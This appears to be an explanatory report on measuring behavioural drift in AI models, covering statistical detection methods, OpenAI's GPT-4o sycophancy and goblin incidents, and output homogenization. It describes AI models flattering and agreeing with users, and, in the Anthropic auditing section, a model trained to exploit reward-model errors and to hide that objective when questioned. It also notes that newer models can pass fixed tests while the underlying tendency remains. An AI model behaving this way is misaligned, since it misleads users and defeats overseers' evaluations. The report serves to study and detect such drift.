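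To use such a count, the tester has to choose a cutoff. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, avoid the choice by trying many. They build on an idea that the statistician John Tukey explained to his students with a story. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring whether the number of significant results was itself surprising. Donoho and Jin take the largest surprise over a range of significance levels α:

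HC = max over α of √n · (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Counting answers above 3 points corresponds to α = 0.00135, and the 134 extra answers give a value of about 3.7. Searching many cutoffs requires a higher alarm threshold, but the threshold grows extremely slowly, like √(2 log log n).

Donoho and Jin write the share of shifted measurements as n^(−β) and the size of the shift as √(2r log n). For large n, a sparse signal is detectable if r exceeds

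- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

Below this boundary every test fails. The maximum test needs r to exceed the second expression for every β, so when β is below 3/4 it misses some detectable changes. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary, and the tester doesn't need to know in advance how many answers will shift (set by β) or by how much (set by r).

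Donoho and Jin also found that, for weaker sparse signals, the most informative cutoff approaches twice the shift as the number of answers grows. Few shifted answers score that high, but ordinary answers become rare even faster as the cutoff rises. With a million answers, the best cutoff for a shift of 1.9 is a little above 3, still below the limit of 3.8.

Cai and Wu (2018) prove in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that, under mild conditions, higher criticism remains optimal for a much wider class of distributions than the bell curve. The tester still has to know how reward scores are distributed when nothing has changed. For dense signals in count data, Arias-Castro and Wang only conjecture that higher criticism is optimal, though its performance was close to that of the chi-squared test in their simulations.

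Higher criticism adds little for the original versions A and B. Version A shifts every output, so averaging the scores works best, and version B's exploits score so high that almost any method finds them. Higher criticism is more useful when exploits score only two or three points above the average, because a single score is then weak evidence of an exploit.

### Watching answers as they arrive

A company usually wants to know about a change as it happens, and manufacturers have had the same problem with production lines for a century. The simplest tool is the Shewhart chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced at Bell Labs in 1924. It plots one measurement at a time and raises an alarm when a point falls more than three standard deviations from the target. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

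Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (Xₙ − μ₀) − k).

Here Xₙ is the latest measurement, μ₀ is the target and k is a small allowance. While the process is on target, the allowance pulls the total down towards zero. A lasting shift larger than k makes the total climb until it passes a limit h. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives the best k as half the shift the chart is meant to catch.

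Engineers compare charts by average run length, the average number of samples before an alarm. The figures below come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control*, a blog post by the statistics software maker JMP, and use k = 0.5 and h = 5 for the CUSUM chart.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
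| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects shifts below about 2.5 standard deviations faster than a Shewhart chart and has fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for larger jumps because it can react fully to a single point.

Version A's shift is below anything in the table, but Bourazas gives an approximation, due to David Siegmund, for a one-sided chart's run length when nothing has changed:

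(e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²).

The run length after a shift δ is calculated with k − δ in place of k. With k = 0.05 and h = 84, the chart gives about one false alarm per million answers, or one a day. It detects version A after about 1,500 answers on average, or about two minutes of traffic. A limit on single scores with the same false-alarm rate would take about 610,000 answers to detect it. Both detection figures exclude the 100-point answers, which would set off either chart on their own.

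A count works better for exploits. Bourazas describes a CUSUM, a kind of running total, for counts. Applied to version B, it would add 1 for each exploit and subtract 0.00042 for every answer. At the old rate of one exploit in 10,000 answers, the total would keep falling back to zero, while at the new rate it would climb by nearly 700 a day.

Engineers often run both kinds of chart together to catch both kinds of shift, but this raises the number of false alarms. In *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes*, Abeygunawardana (2007) simulated a CUSUM chart and a Shewhart chart that each gave a false alarm once in 1,000 samples. Together they gave one in every 510. He also repeats a warning that trying to detect very small shifts can do harm, because every process varies naturally. An assistant's average score will also move by a tenth of a point for harmless reasons, such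 as students returning from holidays and asking harder questions.

### What the calculations assume

These sample sizes assume that answers are independent. Answers in one conversation usually resemble each other, so ten answers to the same user give less information than ten answers to different users. If answers within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3 and the tester takes ten from each, version A needs about 4,000 answers instead of 1,080. Correlation also affects charts. In Bourazas's example, a CUSUM chart designed to give one false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38 when successive observations have a correlation of 0.5.

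The tester also needs a fixed baseline, because if each release becomes the standard for the next, drift can continue indefinitely without any step looking unusual. Suppose version A's drift arrives over ten releases, each scoring 0.01 higher than the last, and the company tests 1,080 answers from each release against the previous release's average. Each test raises an alarm about 9% of the time, only slightly more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. The same test comparing the tenth release with the original assistant catches the full drift 95% of the time.

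Knowing what to measure matters more than the number of answers. A tester who tracks 1,000 traits, and tightens each test to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, needs about 3,060 answers to catch a 0.1 shift in one of them, less than three times as many as for a single trait. But the tester has to include the right trait. One model's growing use of the word "goblin", for example, was obvious once someone counted. Higher criticism could help with words, because a tester could apply it to the counts of every word in the vocabulary without guessing which few had become more common, but it could not find a change in tone that doesn't show up in word counts.

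Finally, the measure must not share the proxy's errors. A larger sample reduces random variation but not bias. In the earlier bell-curve example with errors that favour worse answers, a drift of version A's size lowered true value by about 0.012. Detecting that fall takes more than 70,000 perfect judgments of true value. If the judge shares the reward model's bias toward agreement and overrates the new answers by 0.02, the fall will appear as a gain of 0.008, and a larger sample will make the tester more confident of the wrong conclusion.

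The Auditor has a related weakness. Its examples of genuine quality are answers that raters preferred, though Beigi and colleagues checked them against task-specific measures. They acknowledge that the Auditor may miss failures that come from the preference data itself, as sycophancy can.

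## Why was drift missed when it could have been measured?

OpenAI has published accounts of two drifts that simple counting would have revealed. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, markedly more sycophantic. From late 2025, successive models mentioned goblins increasingly often. OpenAI had far more model answers than it needed to measure either change. It missed the first because its user tests measured approval, which the training had just begun to reward, and because no test measured sycophancy. It underestimated the second because a single mention of a goblin is harmless and nobody had thought to track the word. Neither case is purely diffuse drift, however, since users noticed the change in GPT-4o within days and most of the goblin mentions came from one small part of ChatGPT.

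### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updated ChatGPT by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them into one new model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

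Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because small changes to a reward can add up until it favors behavior it used to discourage.

Suppose a base model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time and the reward favours corrections by 0.3 points. With β = 1, the best model agrees only 24% of the time. Three proposed changes to the reward each favour agreement by 0.12 points. Any one alone raises agreement to 26%, still below the base model's rate. All three together raise it to 31%, because the reward now favours agreement by 0.06 points. A tester needs about 8,000 answers from each version to detect one of these changes reliably, but only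 about 840 to detect all three at once.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and a sycophantic model can also harm users who have no bad intent. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it.

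The A/B test could hardly have detected sycophancy, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just begun to reward. The new model was likely to do well on those ratings whether or not its answers were better. Users can approve even of conversations that seriously harm them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. In rare cases the conversations undermined users' ability to make decisions, and those users at first rated them positively.

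OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't recognize the change as sycophancy. Nobody had told them to look for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it.

No test in the launch process measured sycophancy either, though methods existed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which some models' answers matched the user's stated views more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company hadn't yet made that work part of its launch process. So when a few testers were uneasy but the numbers were favourable, the company relied on the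 numbers.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

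The quick recovery counts against the idea that drift escapes notice. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be so subtle. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That focus may be why the A/B test missed what the public noticed. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, while someone who used the new model all weekend could see that it praised nearly everything.

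However, the rollback removed only the latest jump. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a safety report published with that model, compares the standard GPT-5 model with the most recent GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, GPT-5's answers were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users. The GPT-4o that remained in use after the incident was therefore giving three to four times as many sycophantic answers as its successor, without a comparable outcry. The card has no score for GPT-4o as it was in May 2024, so these figures don't show how much of that sycophancy came from updates. Known incidents are also a biased sample of drift, because companies usually write reports only about changes that have become large.

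### The goblins

In the second case, OpenAI found the drift while looking into a different complaint. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users said it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include those words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. Counting words is easy, but OpenAI counted these only because an employee happened to notice them. The habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

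Even then, the numbers did not look especially alarming to OpenAI. One "little goblin" in an answer can be charming, as the company points out, and nobody reading that answer would report a fault. OpenAI found the source only after GPT-5.4, when its staff and users saw a bigger rise. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

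The researchers then took outputs from reward training and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI offered about GPT-4o, since it identifies a particular reward and the direction of its effect.

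OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was told to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction. The company describes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model wrote more of them. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Where fine-tuning comes before reward training, a habit in the samples becomes part of the next base model. A KL penalty then no longer discourages the habit, and a comparison with the base model doesn't reveal it.

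In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of both, and a further search found related tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

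The goblins were easier to trace than most drift would be. Two-thirds of the goblin mentions came from one personality, so the researchers knew which reward to suspect. They would not have had that clue if the same number had been spread evenly across ChatGPT. But the goblins did little damage, and OpenAI might have investigated a more worrying habit sooner.

### Comparing each model with the last

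A rise of 175% stands out even in a comparison with the previous version, but smaller changes may not, and developers' published scores make longer comparisons difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets have changed. Those are sensible reasons to update a test, but the changes also prevent readers from comparing several years of reports to see whether a trait has drifted.

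Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, instead of only with the previous generation, can change the conclusion. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight of Google's Gemini models from three generations on the same 350 prompts, under three sets of instructions. A judge model scored each answer for sycophancy from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. With no special instructions, the average rose from 1.90 for the Gemini 2.0 models to 2.64 for the 2.5 models. The best of the 3.0 models then averaged 1.42 over all three sets of instructions, against 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model was a clear improvement on the 2.5 generation but almost no improvement on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

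The evidence is modest. Keough worked alone, and his judge was the same Gemini 3.0 model that got the best score. His five human raters included himself and three family members. Still, a developer could cheaply run this kind of study on its own models if it keeps the old ones.

### Searching for a hidden cause

OpenAI's researchers traced the goblins using training outputs and reward scores that nobody outside the company could see. A 2025 Anthropic experiment suggests how much such access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have many small quirks with one common cause, then asked four teams to find that cause.

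The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents in which reward models make 52 particular mistakes, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes. It began to exploit the other five as well, and even new ones that it read about in a news article during a conversation. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked. Further training taught it to hide this when questioned.

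The quirks appeared in ordinary answers. For instance, the model inserted the populations of countries and the atomic numbers of elements, and ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself. The teams did not know what caused the quirks. To succeed, a team had to trace the poem endings to the supposed errors of reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors.

Three teams had the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and samples of its training data. Two of them could also use sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

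| Team | Access | Hours until the team found the cause | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Not found after 14+ | 70+ |

The fourth team identified fewer than 15% of the quirks. It did notice odd behaviour, and once came close when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. But the team couldn't rule out that Anthropic had trained each quirk directly. Checking the training data would often have settled that. Users who noticed ChatGPT's goblins were in much the same position.

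The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in one of their datasets. These documents probably made the search easier than it would be for real drift, because they stated the cause outright. Marks and colleagues caution that some of their methods may work less well when behaviour comes from "more diffuse training influences". GPT-4o's sycophancy presumably came from such influences, since its likely causes included a slight preference spread across many user ratings. The training in concealment made the search harder than it would be for most drift. Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are also too few to measure how much each kind of access helped.

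### Has sycophancy fallen?

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. Outside research also found less sycophancy in GPT-5. Klem and Peters describe an earlier study in which a model played the user in long conversations with ChatGPT. Average sycophancy intensity, on a scale up to 3, was 1.66 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with GPT-5.

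Anthropic also reports progress. From about 639,000 conversations with Claude in March and April 2026, it selected those in which people asked for personal guidance and used a classifier to detect sycophancy. Willison (2026) quotes the results: Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic changed its training data to reduce this, and its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" but found slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic noticed this change because it was measuring such answers, and correcting one drift can start another in the opposite direction.

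Whether these improvements reach users depends partly on where researchers test. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which used mainly the API, which lets developers' programs send prompts to a model. Most people use an app or website instead, where the company may add its own instructions. Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to four models both ways, using people's accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it validated a user whom Reddit readers had judged to be at fault, softened its criticism or accepted the user's framing. They also checked whether a model told both sides in the same conflict that they were right.

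Across the four measures, the sycophancy rate was higher in the consumer version than through the API for ChatGPT (82% versus 64%), Claude (64% versus 45%) and Gemini (57% versus 47%), but lower for DeepSeek (61% versus 68%). Some of the behaviour counted is ordinary tact, so the rates overstate the harm. The differences between versions matter more, because a review that tests only the API may miss drift that the company's own instructions add to the consumer product.

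The choice of test also matters. SycEval mainly measures explicit agreement with users' factual claims, whereas ELEPHANT, the test that Klem and Peters adapted, measures how much a model protects a user's self-image. In an earlier study, Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. Pass/fail tests miss even more. In Keough's audit, whether an answer refused or complied accounted for only 29% of the variation in the same judge's sycophancy scores, since an answer can decline a request and still flatter the person who made it.

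Most tests are also short. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one model played a user who was confidently wrong and never gave in. It argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns, making a new argument each time. The table shows how often four models ended up asserting the false claim or stereotype as a general truth.

| | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
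|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A five-turn test would have recorded GPT-5.6 Terra as never endorsing a stereotype. Ignorance explains little of the drift. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the turns they analysed in which the model gave way. The figures for false claims do include the 2–8% of cases in which a model didn't know the right answer. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, and Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, though a human rater agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.

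Falling sycophancy scores may also overstate progress, because developers now train against them. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, so that score is a proxy reward too. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, welcomes the drop in obvious flattery but raises the concern that such training will eventually produce flattery users don't notice. ChatGPT's users disagree about whether this has already happened. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist tried five leading prompts on ChatGPT, which firmly rejected a myth about the brain but, after a short chat, rated the journalist's intelligence as "clearly above average".

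A much larger experiment shows how a model can improve on one test while the underlying tendency remains. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and compared how often they said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" and to "Luna is the better choice, right?" Older models tended to agree slightly more with the "right?" version, and newer ones tended to agree less. The effect went from +4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On this test alone, the newest models seem to resist people who seek agreement.

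Newer models don't resist the same preference when it is worded differently. When the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often after this wording. Both options were reasonable, so agreeing didn't make the answers less accurate, and Parikh can't tell why newer models react to "right?" this way. If developers had trained them on similar questions, a fixed test would, in his phrase, "read as cured".

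The result also depends on the neutral question, so the same models can look strongly resistant to "right?" or barely affected by it. When Parikh asked "Should I go with Luna?" instead, models said yes far more often, which left more room for "right?" to lower agreement. "Right?" then lowered agreement by an average of 17 points, compared with 7 for the original question and 1 when the question named both cats.

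Parikh suggests changing the wording of the test with every release, so that developers can't train models to pass it. Developers then can't compare a new model's score with an old model's published score. They have to run the old model on the new wording, which they can do only while the old model is still available. Three of Parikh's 106 models went out of service before he could test them on all his wordings.

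## Can a loss of variety be seen in any single output?

No single output can reveal a loss of variety, because each one may be as good as before. Comparing six answers to the same prompt can reveal it. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of outputs across prompts, users or models, so it exists only in the collection, whereas flattery and goblins were present in individual answers, even when one answer gave no cause for complaint. It is an improvement when a model settles on the right answer to a sum, but usually a loss when a model tells everyone the same story. Researchers agree that current models repeat themselves, but disagree about how much of the measured similarity is abnormal and how much of it comes from reward training.

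### Ten openings for a story

Suppose a story could begin in ten equally good ways. The base model uses each opening 10% of the time. After reward training, the model uses one of them 91% of the time and each of the others 1%. An editor who judges each story on its own will approve all of them, both from before the training and from after it.

The usual measure of spread is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

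where p is the share of each opening. It is zero if the model always uses the same opening and highest if it uses all of them equally. Here it falls from log 10 = 2.30 nats to 0.50 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of openings, meaning how many equally common openings would have the same entropy.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 2.30 | 0.50 |
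| Effective number of openings | 10 | 1.6 |
| Chance that two stories share an opening | 10% | 83% |
| Different openings among ten users' stories, on average | 6.5 | 1.9 |

If training is equally likely to have favoured any of the ten openings, a tester who doesn't know which one it favoured learns nothing from one story, because each opening has a 10% chance of appearing under either model. But among six stories written for the same prompt, at least four share an opening about 1% of the time with the base model and 99% of the time with the trained one. Repeating a prompt therefore makes this change easy to detect, whereas Version A's drift took about 1,080 answers. A test that asks a thousand different questions once each may still miss the loss of variety.

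The KL divergence from the base model also reflects the change. It is 1.80 nats, 360 times version A's, and equals the entropy lost, because the base model used all openings equally. But a developer can't tell from the divergence what has changed, and a model that had learned to stop making mistakes could have the same divergence.

Real models come close to this example. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, each from a different developer, using five short prompts such as "Tell me a story". Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara. "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in contemporary novels. Someone who received one story about Elias and his lighthouse would have no reason to suspect that many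 other people had received one too.

### Why training narrows the choice

If one of ten good openings scores even slightly higher than the rest, a program that maximizes average reward does best by using that opening every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to the objective itself and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting it.

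If one of the ten openings scores 0.45 points more than the others, the best model under a penalty of β = 0.1 per nat uses that opening 91% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, raters would prefer it to another opening only 61% of the time. Since the ten openings are equally good, the whole gap is reward error. The same paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If the favourite scored 1.45 and the others 1, the model would then use the favourite 14% of the time.

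Reward models seem to produce arbitrary gaps of this kind. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely when people considered the answers about equally good. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because correlations tend to weaken when the ratings differ less. But training still magnifies gaps in the scores, whether or not they reflect differences in quality.

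The gaps may also have a consistent direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters like familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

r = true usefulness + α · log π₀(y) + noise,

where π₀(y) is the base model's probability of writing answer y, their measure of how typical it is. Among answers that are equally useful, the best model then uses each in proportion to

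π₀(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and training exaggerates any preference the base model already had. If the base model used ten openings exactly 10% of the time each, training would leave those shares unchanged. But if it used one opening 19% of the time and the other nine 9% each, then with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ would be 6 and the first opening's share would rise to 91%.

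The team looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. Raters had judged both answers in each pair equally correct, but on average they found the more typical one more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model the team used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that α is positive, but weaker evidence of how strong the sharpening is, because the team fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would greatly exaggerate the effect on long answers.

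A preference for typical text is not always a mistake. The team matched its pairs for correctness but not for clarity, and familiar phrasing may be easier to follow. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. It cites a study in which raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, increased incoherence more than novelty.

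Typicality bias doesn't obviously explain the lighthouses either. "Elias" was rare in the fiction used to pretrain Olmo 3, one of the four models. The theory could still be right, since it concerns what a base model tends to write when asked for a story, not how common a name is overall. But all four models had been trained further, so their stories don't show what a base model would write.

### Repetition within and between models

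In the best-known study of repetition, Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and typically near 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

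In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was also high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. In the study's best-known example, the models' metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

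Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of the study with 15 newer models and found nearly the same average similarity, 0.805, but they dispute what it means. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity between answers to different questions, which is only 0.1–0.2, though they describe this as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so a real excess remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering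 the same question.

The reanalysis confirmed that the river was the dominant metaphor, but it did not find two clusters. A language model labelled what each metaphor compared time to, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original team's. Weaving accounted for only 3.3% of the originals, and the rest were many rare alternatives. Among new answers that offered one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.9, only slightly more than in the example of the ten openings. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other topics would have made a weaker example.

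Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and human writers might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers on a small scale but suspected that language models had written most of them.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combined five datasets of ideas from people and from GPT-3 or GPT-4, which are now old models. In all five, the AI ideas were more alike than the human ones. The difference ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations, so its direction is much more certain than its size. The human ideas came from many people and the AI ideas from very few models, but that is a fair comparison for homogenization because many people now consult the same few models.

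*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 models. Individual poems seemed distinctive, but the collection as a whole relied heavily on a few stock words, opening phrases and rhymes. The rarer poems were very diverse, however, which complicates the idea that all models are converging on the same style.

### What happens to people's writing

When people take ideas from the same model, their work can become more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* by asking 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned each writer to have no AI help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had help.

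Stories by writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than unaided stories. The writers who had scored lowest on an earlier creativity test gained most. But access to AI also made stories more similar to the average of their group, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.72 points with five. These shifts are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range that the unaided stories spanned.

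Each writer was better off, and no rater could have noticed the loss of variety, because each rater read only six stories. The random assignment makes it clear that access to the ideas caused the similarity, but not that reward training did, since a shared book of writing prompts might have had the same effect.

The change is visible on a much larger scale in published science. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analysed 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each of 26,657 words, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. A total of 379 style words, such as "crucial" and "notably", were well above their predicted levels. The COVID-19 pandemic had also changed the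 vocabulary, but mostly by adding words for new subjects.

Kobak and colleagues then counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a list of such markers. The excess over the predicted number suggests that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The method can't tell whether someone used a model on any particular abstract, since people wrote "crucial" long before ChatGPT. It also can't separate model-written text from the writing of people who have picked up models' vocabulary. And it measures a shared change of style, not a narrowing of ideas, since researchers could all use "notably" more often and still study as many different things.

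### When convergence is a loss

True value is defined for single outputs, so it can't capture this kind of harm. All ten story openings are equally good, so the average true value is the same after training as before. If the favourite were slightly better than the others, the average would rise. Any loss is in the value of the collection, which depends on what people want the outputs for.

On questions with one right answer, convergence is mostly a gain. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt at every stage of the open model Olmo 3's training. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, and the finished reasoning version was right 93% of the time. The finished version's 16 answers amounted to only 1.3 effectively different ones, but that loss of variety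 matters little when the answer is correct.

The team also measured how much variety disappeared among correct answers alone. On short programming problems, this accounted for 38% of the total loss, so most of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, it accounted for 83%, so most of the alternatives the model stopped using were also correct.

The results for stories were different again. A judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. This helps someone who wants one story, but a magazine that wants twenty would get many similar ones.

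Variety matters most when people will choose the best of many ideas. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten independent ideas is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. Suppose training makes the average idea half a standard deviation better but gives the ideas a correlation of 0.8. The best of ten is then on average only 1.2 standard deviations above the old average. The training would give people who ask for one idea a better one on average, but leave a company that chooses from ten with a worse product. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) similarly argues that groups need to protect their pool of independent ideas from early agreement.

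A loss of variety also leads to shared errors. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a report, all three miss the same fault about once in a thousand. If all three rely on a model that always misses the same 10%, they all miss it once in ten. Each review is as good as before, but the second and third no longer catch anything the first missed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes research on this problem, which is called algorithmic monoculture.

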